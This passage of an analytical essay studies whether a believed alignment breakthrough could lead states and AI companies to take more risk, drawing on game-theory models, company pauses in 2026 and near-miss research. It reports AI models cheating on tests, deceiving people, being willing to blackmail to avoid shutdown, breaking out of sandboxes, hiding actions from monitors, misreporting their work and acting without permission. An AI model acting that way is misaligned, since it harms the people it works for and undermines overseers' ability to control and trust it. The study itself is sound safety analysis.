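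Subsidies are another way to keep cautious companies in the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the effect of making computing power cheaper for AI developers. If one developer is much more safety-conscious than the others, subsidising that developer can improve safety more than subsidising a rival, depending on how the developers' risks combine. But when extra safety greatly reduces performance, it is better in the model to subsidise the developer that is stronger at performance research. Cheaper computing for everyone could help or harm, depending on whether it increases safety or performance more.

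The argument about uneven adoption is conjecture, and its weakest point is the assumption that safety work slows a company down. Some safeguards take time, and a cautious company may refuse profitable contracts. But customers may prefer a more reliable system, so better alignment could help a cautious company compete. The argument is most plausible for safeguards that customers do not notice or value. A cautious company that falls behind might also cut its own safety work to catch up, which would increase the danger even if the company had never felt any safer.

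## What a believed alignment breakthrough would do between rival states

Laws can bind all the companies in a country, but no authority stands above the United States and China. Either government might also see the other's success in AI as a threat to its survival. The argument that an alignment breakthrough could be dangerous between such rivals has four premises:

1. Each state holds back from the most advanced AI partly because it fears losing control of it.
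2. A state that believes it has made an alignment breakthrough fears this less.
3. That state then builds more advanced AI.
4. Its rival notices, and either races or tries to stop it.

The first three premises describe risk compensation by a government, but the fourth does not, because the rival is responding to a threat and may have no new protection of its own. Researchers have modelled parts of this sequence, but nobody has observed the whole of it, so the argument is conjecture.

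### How fear of losing control could restrain a state

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that racing makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but that the prospect of such an advantage also makes the race self-defeating. A rival might go to war to stop the project. The winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. If the winner kept control, the few people in command of the system could overthrow their own government.

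In one example, a government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds.

Suppose instead that either country would have a 30% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. The American government now holds back, because 30% is worse than the 20% chance that China builds one, which it would count as a disaster even if China kept control. The world still faces a 6% chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence (0.2 × 0.3). American researchers then find a method that cuts their own country's risk to 10%, and their government builds before China can. By its own estimate, the government has cut its chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, but the world's chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence has risen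 from 6% to 10%. Everyone else would be safer only if the method cut the American risk below 6%.

Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and restraint a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, both states score 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state that sees a probability p of its rival holding back should do the same if

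10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A believed breakthrough makes racing alone more attractive. If the lone racer's score rose from 2 to 9 and nothing else changed, each state would need to be more than 50% sure of the other. Above 10, each would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

Alignment would remove only one of the three dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, so it would weaken their case against racing but not eliminate it. The danger of war might even grow, because a superintelligence that obeys its government is a more useful weapon than one that might not.

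### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes another source of restraint, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state expects its rivals to disable any project that could let it dominate them. Rivals could begin with spying and hidden tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.

The threat of sabotage does not depend on a shared fear of losing control, because a sufficiently powerful AI system endangers other states even if the rival that built it keeps control. If states believe there has been an alignment breakthrough, they have less reason to sabotage a rival's system for fear that it will escape, but more reason to do so for fear of how the rival will use it.

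Hendrycks and his co-authors say that without coordination, a state's decision to let AI systems conduct AI research without people depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. They worry that leaders might accept a risk above 10% to avoid falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If a breakthrough cut the risk from 30% to 10%, a government that accepts 20% would go ahead, but one with Compton's limit would not.

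If states no longer feared losing control of AI, their restraint would depend more on the threat of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security could make cyberattacks ineffective, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

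Sabotage could also undo the breakthrough. Hendrycks and his co-authors list tampering with training data and model parameters among the methods of sabotage. If a rival secretly did this to a well-aligned system, the system's developers might keep trusting it after it had stopped being safe.

### Whether fear is what holds governments back

The first premise is the most doubtful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the players deploy. If a state is sure that its rival will deploy soon, and that the two systems are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, waiting gives the rival the prize without making the world safer. The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same whether the state deploys or waits, so it does not affect the choice.

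If Tan is right, a breakthrough would not speed anyone up, just as it would not speed up a single developer already working at full speed. But Tan's result depends on the rival deploying even if the other state holds back. In the example above, China had only a 20% chance of building superintelligence, so American restraint lowered the danger. Tan contrasts this model with an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race at all and a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. The first premise is therefore more plausible before states have committed to a race.

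In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also model the earlier choice between racing and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad a catastrophe must seem before a state would rather pause. If it seems bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it seems less bad, evenly matched states pause only if they trust each other, and if it seems milder still, they race. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. A believed breakthrough would push states back towards racing, because it would make a catastrophe seem less likely.

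Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, but much of their evidence comes from open letters by researchers and from opinion polls, which don't show what heads of government fear. The demands for restraint are also conditional. In one poll they cite, 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A convincing breakthrough would seem to meet that condition, so public pressure for restraint could fade even if the government itself had never feared uncontrolled AI.

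American officials have expressed more concern about falling behind China than about losing control of AI. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", though he added that some guardrails were possible (Raj 2026, *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*). Rendall and colleagues say that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They note a cost-cutting drive in early 2025 that targeted recently hired federal staff, including most of those working on AI.

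However, the United States has not acted as if it were in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. These sales are not evidence of fear either, since they help American companies and also help China build more capable AI.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to people and organizations linked to the United States. Chinese companies are less restrained. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. If the Chinese government is holding back, the reason may be limited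 access to chips or greater interest in other uses of AI.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". This is consistent with a shared fear of losing control, but governments also hold talks to avoid misunderstandings, improve trade relations or learn about a rival's plans. An agreement to talk doesn't require either side to slow down.

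The public record therefore only weakly supports the first premise, particularly for the United States. Even if a breakthrough did not make the United States move faster, China might react if it came to see an obedient American superintelligence as a greater threat than an unreliable one.

### Four kinds of breakthrough

If fear does restrain both states, the effect of a breakthrough depends on whether it is real and whether the discoverer shares it. The table continues the earlier example, in which the world began with a 6% chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence. A real breakthrough cuts the risk of each project that uses it from 30% to 10%, while a mistaken one leaves it at 30%. The last column assumes that both states build and that their risks are independent.

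| Breakthrough | Who compensates | What the rival can infer | Risk if only the discoverer builds | Risk if both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and secret | The discoverer | The discoverer is building, but not why | 10% | 37% |
| Real and shared | Both | The method works, if tests are reliable | 10% | 19% |
| Mistaken and secret | The discoverer | The same as when it is real and secret | 30% | 51% |
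| Mistaken and shared | Both, unless someone finds the error | Possibly that the method fails | 30% | 51% |

A secret breakthrough is dangerous because a rival state can see how the other side responds to it but not why. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be almost impossible to hide, because it would need enormous data centres. An alignment method would be easier to hide, since it might be only a few pages of instructions. China could therefore see a cautious America suddenly start building and not know whether it had solved alignment or stopped caring about it. Announcing a breakthrough without giving details would not help much, since a reckless government could make the same claim.

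The rival might also conclude that alignment is easier than it had thought. It would then become more confident without having a method, and if the original breakthrough was mistaken, both states would be acting on the same error. If a spy stole the method, the rival would no longer be relying on confidence alone. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union, so a breakthrough may not stay secret for long.

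A state could easily mistake partial progress for a complete solution. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that controlling a single AI system is very different from controlling a large population of systems that rapidly design their own successors. They do not expect one technique to be enough for controlling such a population, because each new generation could bring dangers that the last one lacked.

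### What knowing about a rival changes

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. In the model, races are on balance less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when a small lead makes victory much more likely. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win.

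This exception matters for superintelligence. If the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, even a small lead could be very valuable. Publishing an alignment breakthrough might then reveal that the two states were close and lead both to cut other safety work. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled knowledge of capabilities. Knowledge of alignment methods could have different effects, because a rival could also use it to make its own systems safer.

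Openness about decisions to stop may be more useful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and suggests that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop once the risk outweighs the gain from going further. If each learns this too slowly, or has too little trust that the other is rational, both may race until disaster strikes. A government that realized its breakthrough was mistaken might therefore hesitate to stop unless its rival could quickly confirm that it had stopped.

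### Sharing alignment methods

Rendall and colleagues argue that states should share solutions to alignment, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Sharing alignment methods could also show that a state wants to avoid a race.

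The table supports this argument when both states will build anyway. Sharing a real breakthrough then reduces the risk from 37% to 19%. It also gives foreign researchers a chance to find a mistake the discoverer missed.

If fear had been holding both states back, sharing the method could make things worse. If neither state changed its behaviour, the method would cut the original risk from 6% to 2%, because China would still have only a 20% chance of building, and a 10% risk of losing control if it did. If both states built, the risk would rise to 19%. The method would have to cut each project's risk to about 3% for this to be as safe as the original restraint. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent.

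The comparison with permissive action links is also imperfect because better alignment can make an AI system more useful for research, cyberattacks and war, whereas locking a warhead doesn't make it more destructive. A state that shares an alignment method may therefore give its rival a more effective weapon, so governments have a reason to keep such methods secret even when sharing them would reduce accidents.

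Sharing would be safer if the two states also agreed on how far to advance. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize can remove the incentive to deploy too early. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections don't have to be perfect, because a state in a trust dilemma can hold back without being certain that its rival will. But in the earlier example, the confidence each state needed to hold back rose from 11% to 50% when racing alone became more attractive, so inspections that were good enough before a breakthrough might not be afterwards.

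## What AI companies did when their confidence in alignment changed

If AI companies compensate for better alignment, they should accept more capability risk when their confidence in alignment rises and less when it falls, even if competition and customer demand stay the same. No study has isolated this effect. Companies seldom publish their risk estimates, and their models became much more capable during 2025 and 2026, while their confidence was changing. But their confidence both rose and fell within about a year, so their decisions offer some evidence.

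The real events were far from a clean test of how confidence in alignment affects a company's behavior. A clean test would need a change in confidence unrelated to capability, such as a company discovering that a bug in its tests had made its models look worse aligned than they were. If the company then brought a release forward while its rivals and customers did nothing new, its increased confidence would be the likely cause.

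### Growing optimism in late 2025

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was nervous in early 2025. Companies had begun to train models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that some of these models cheated on coding tests, deceived people or were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. He says an internal memo he wrote about his concerns "didn't age well".

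Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing, in which one AI agent puts a model in a tempting situation and tries to make it misbehave, and another model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in these audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, but Leike thought this explained little of the improvement.

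Other researchers also became less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He took fewer precautions because he felt safer, which resembles risk compensation, but his decision does not show that any company took more risk.

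Most of this confidence concerned existing models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of an internal Anthropic document, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". Leike considered the alignment of superhuman systems unsolved, because researchers may not be able to read and understand their output as they can with today's models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes alignment as improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes of more capable models. A company that accepted these views would have grounds to release another model like its current ones, but not to build a vastly more capable one.

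### What companies loosened

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In the same month, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability, the second-highest level in its safety policy.

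Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is weak evidence of risk compensation, although the timing fits. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections. This argument about competition would apply even if Anthropic's confidence in alignment had not changed. A promise to pause when control fails also barely constrains a company that expects to stay in control, so Anthropic had more reason to drop it if it thought it might have to pause.

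New models were both more capable and better aligned, but better alignment need not have caused the gains in capability. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models gave companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. On this view, competition produced both improvements.

Philip Trammell conjectured that an earlier case of compensation came from training on human feedback, in which a model learns to give the answers that people rate highly. He suggested that this training made companies comfortable releasing stronger models than they otherwise would have. This is plausible, since a company has good reason to hold back a chatbot that insults its users. But the training also made models much easier to use, which gave companies a commercial reason to release them. Internal records could help separate the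 two motives if they showed that a company had finished a model, withheld it as unsafe and released it only after this training.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company's largest planned run would stay on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment".

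It restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI therefore took less risk when its confidence fell and more when it had better safeguards, as risk compensation predicts. The company reported that this restraint came at great cost and delayed its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. However, it did not slow all of its research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that in mid-August, while the largest run was still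 on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since at least January 2025.

Greater capability may explain the pauses just as well as lower confidence in alignment. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level, in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model even during development. OpenAI cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident in explaining the slowdown, so it might have held back some work even if no agent had misbehaved. Much of the repair work also concerned isolation and network security, so it made misbehaviour easier to contain but gave OpenAI no reason to think its models were better aligned.

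### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The release of Astra is probably the clearest case of rising confidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called it "our most aligned model to date" and the first that the company considered Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for Sol.

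OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, but restricted its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The company therefore accepted a more dangerous capability after better alignment results, and kept part of the safety gain by limiting access. Nobody can calculate how much of the gain the more dangerous capability offset, because OpenAI did not publish an estimate of total risk before or after.

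Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". If the tests missed failures, some of the perceived gain in alignment did not make the model safer.

### The autumn pause and the cancelled model

Later in September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

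Outsiders could confirm only part of this. Reuters reported in October that two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

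OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission. The cancellation supports the idea that lower confidence leads to restraint better than the summer pauses do, because OpenAI compared the model's alignment with its predecessor's and found a decline. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to cancel, since a model that misreports its work is a worse product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

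OpenAI continued to release other models after the cancellation. Its *Safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6 Cyber in November. On 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

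OpenAI therefore released a more capable model without a clear gain in alignment. But it added safeguards, which may have made the company more confident about the whole system. Competition could also explain the release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that it came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed to beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work.

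### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic told Axios that it had also delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data. Exame, which summarized the Axios report on 24 November, added that Anthropic had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Employees of both companies said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than earlier ones. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training even more advanced versions.

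Neither company had announced a general halt by then. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. He had previously written on OpenAI's website that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

A fall in confidence could explain Anthropic's delay, but so could the models' increased capability. Astra had also become more capable before OpenAI's summer pauses. Most of the known pauses lasted days or weeks, so they show that companies will wait for repairs, but not whether they would accept less capable models if the repairs failed.

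### Rules that make capability depend on safeguards

OpenAI's written rules already allow more capable models once the safety evidence is good enough. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from deploying a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says its new requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward".

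OpenAI wants to base these decisions partly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company admits that a full safety case for AI, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, is still an aspiration.

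The guidelines call for records of dissent and for approval by senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety. They also recommend tamper-proof logs and a monitoring system that can pause a training run automatically. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company following them would still need other rules for deployment.

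A rule of this kind can either hold a company back or give it permission to grow. Suppose that a rule allows a training run only if the chance of a serious accident is at most 1%. With current safeguards, a modest run carries a 1% risk and a large run carries 4%. New safeguards then cut both risks to a quarter of what they were:

| Company | Risk before | Run after the new safeguards | Risk after | Offset |
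|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 1%, modest run | Large | 1% | 100% |
| Ignores the rule | 4%, large run | Large | 1% | 0% |
| Would stay cautious anyway | 1%, modest run | Modest | 0.25% | 0% |

The company that follows the rule has the highest offset, but it was still safer than the company that ignored the rule, because it did not start the large run while the risk was 4%. A company can therefore have a high offset because it held back earlier. But if the cautious company treats the rule as permission and moves to the large run, its risk is 1% instead of 0.25%. The effect of a conditional rule depends on what the company would have done without it, which outsiders rarely know.

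Limiting the risk of each run also does not limit the total risk. If every run carries an independent 1% risk of a serious accident, ten runs have a 9.6% chance of at least one, and 20 runs have an 18.2% chance. A company could obey the rule every time and still become more dangerous by training more models. The calculation assumes that the company estimates the risk correctly. If a model passes a safety test because it recognizes that it is being tested, the rule permits more capability without any extra safety.

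The restarts in August and October may therefore show managers becoming bolder as they felt safer, or a company carrying out a plan to wait for repairs. The two would look the same to outsiders. Altman supported the second explanation in a post quoted by tbreak, saying that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

### How much freedom people give AI agents

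Risk compensation could also happen among people who use AI. A user who trusts an agent more may check its actions less to save time, but the agent can do more damage if nobody approves what it does.

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people used Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The increase is consistent with growing trust, but it could also be a selection effect, because people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every action to intervening when something looked wrong, which is not necessarily less careful.

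Sandboxes, which restrict the files and websites an agent can reach, have a more direct effect. Anthropic said in October 2025 that adding one to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. This was part of the purpose, because people have less need to check an agent that can do little harm. Anthropic did not measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented or how many happened because people checked less, so it is unknown how far the second number offsets the first. If a sandbox fails, as OpenAI's did in July, a user who has stopped checking may not notice what the agent is doing.

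AI companies themselves delegate a lot of work to agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to Kahn. The median researcher spent over $600 a day on computing for agents, and the heaviest users spent more than ten times as much. The researchers were clearly still willing to use agents after the Hugging Face incident, but these figures don't measure how closely anyone supervised the agents.

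Leike says that Claude wrote little of his team's research code at Anthropic in early 2025, but now writes almost all of it and reads most of the test transcripts. Better capability would explain much of this change even if trust had stayed the same. A commenter on his essay worried that closely related models would make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent researcher to catch them. If so, confidence in alignment could weaken the checks that are supposed to justify that confidence.

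### Hedlund's conditions in an AI company

James Hedlund's first condition is that people notice the safety change. AI companies notice improvements easily because they run alignment tests on each new model, but they can miss losses of safety. OpenAI did not catch the failures of its long-running model in testing before people used the model, and outside reviewers had to find some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. A company might therefore respond fully to measured gains while overlooking a decline elsewhere.

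The change must also affect how the work goes or how safe people feel. Better alignment does both, because a model that stays within its instructions needs less supervision and is easier to sell. That makes it more like better brakes, which drivers notice, than a signpost that breaks away in a crash. Containment seems closer to the signpost because it matters mainly after a model misbehaves, but OpenAI restarted training after improving containment. A company may therefore respond even to protection that its customers never notice.

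AI companies also have a strong motive to take risks. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, and a better model attracts both customers and investors. But the motive depends on a company's position. thezvi argued in September that Anthropic could afford to delay its next top models because its current one was ahead, unless a rival caught up. A trailing company might therefore respond more strongly to an alignment gain than a company with a comfortable lead.

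Hedlund's final condition is that the people involved have control over the risk. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends, though a board committee oversees their decisions. They can also approve new training runs, so they meet this condition. Outsiders could take away some of their control. In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards.

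## One-shot catastrophe and missing feedback

A driver who trusts new brakes too much will probably skid or scrape a bumper long before killing anyone, and can then slow down. Motor insurers see thousands of claims a year, so they soon learn if a safety device does less than its maker promised. An AI developer that trusted an alignment method too much might get no such warning, because the first serious failure could kill everyone.

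Even drivers judge some dangers badly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why We Worry About Shark Attacks, Not Car Crashes* describes a study in which people turned a dial to show how risky each moment of a simulated drive felt. Their ratings largely matched official risk scores, but they underrated intersections, ditches and roadside poles, perhaps because most drivers pass thousands of poles without hitting one.

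Feedback can also make people less watchful. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, a study using driving videos, found that people were more likely to miss hazards, even very dangerous ones, when hazards were rare. The effect was much smaller when participants received no feedback.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose that every deployment of an AI system has the same chance p of causing a disaster, and that the deployments are independent. The chance of n deployments without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is approximately

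3 ÷ n

After 30 safe deployments, the upper bound on the risk per deployment is therefore about 10%. If the true risk were 5% per deployment, a developer would have a 21% chance of getting through all 30 without a disaster. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 safe deployments, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

Statisticians call this the Rule of Three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

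The upper bound is not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Assuming the new one was probably similar, Winkler et al. calculated a 95% upper bound of 0.11%.

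AI has no comparable earlier product, so estimates of its risk depend mostly on the starting assumption. Suppose that one developer begins with an estimated risk of 10% per deployment and another with 0.1%, and that they give these estimates as much weight as evidence from 10 and 1,000 past deployments, respectively. After 30 safe deployments, the standard formula for updating the estimates lowers the first to 2.5% and leaves the second at almost 0.1%, so the two developers still disagree by a factor of about 25 despite having seen the same record.

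Using the upper bound to be cautious can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. If doctors had used the Rule of Three to estimate the rate of false alarms, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues used what experts knew about the test and calculated about 5%. A developer that assumed a high rate of false alarms in its monitoring could similarly dismiss the first real alarm.

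A more serious problem is that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, points out. Thirty copies of one model share the same flaws, so they are not 30 independent trials. A more capable model may be able to do harm that its predecessors could not, so its probability of causing harm cannot be assumed to be the same as theirs.

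Suppose there is a 20% chance that an alignment method stops working once a system can outwit its monitors. Weaker systems would behave well whether or not the method has this flaw, so their clean record is no evidence either way. After 3,000 safe deployments, the Rule of Three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the weaker systems' failure rate, but the chance that the method will fail on the stronger system is still 20%.

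### Near misses

People often draw the wrong lesson from disasters that almost happened. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager in a story. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who failed.

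In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt the situation was less dangerous but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so their choice is harder to explain as sensible learning from a good record.

A few escapes are weak evidence of safety. If each storm has a 20% chance of wrecking a house, about half of houses will survive three storms.

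*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the research to storms threatening a house, a cruise and an oil rig. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that a near miss can instead prompt caution if people see it as a disaster that almost happened. When a tree falls beside a house, the owner may feel lucky or vulnerable, and visible damage makes feeling vulnerable more likely.

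Dillon and Tinsley later tested this with a hurricane threat in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015). They found that people who read about an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about a near miss with obvious harm or about no near miss. The first group was also more optimistic in general, but no more willing to take risks for their own sake.

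These experiments used hypothetical decisions, and real behaviour may be less sensitive. Dillon describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people had evacuated. The unnecessary evacuation only slightly affected how people there responded to Hurricane Fran later that year. However, people who return to an undamaged house have experienced a false alarm, and may not feel that they survived a dangerous storm.

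Publishing risk figures does not reliably make up for missing experience. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, people insuring their property lowered their risk estimates as information about earthquakes spread, according to *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016). They may have been correcting an exaggerated fear, but the information did not make them more cautious.

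If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and engineers stop it, the company's managers might conclude that their defences work or that the defences nearly failed. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that it treated at least some incidents as warnings.

### How missing feedback affects compensation

Missing feedback could weaken risk compensation. If an alignment method halves the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody will see fewer catastrophes, so the method may not make anyone feel safer. This argument resembles O'Neill and Williams's objection that drivers cannot feel a fall in the national injury rate. But AI developers see test scores, which can make them feel safer even when they have no evidence about catastrophes.

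If a developer takes more risks because it overestimates a safety method, missing feedback leaves the mistake uncorrected. Suppose a developer makes five deployments a year, each with a 2% risk of catastrophe. It then adopts a method that it believes cuts the risk per deployment to 0.2%, and makes 50 deployments a year. It estimates that the yearly risk is still about 10%. If the method does nothing, the yearly risk has risen from about 10% to 64%.

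The developer has a 36% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe, and its 50 safe deployments would then seem to prove it right. A driver who overestimated new brakes this badly would probably have had several minor crashes by then. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone able to examine the record will find no such catastrophe in it, however high the risk was.

### Systems that recognize a test

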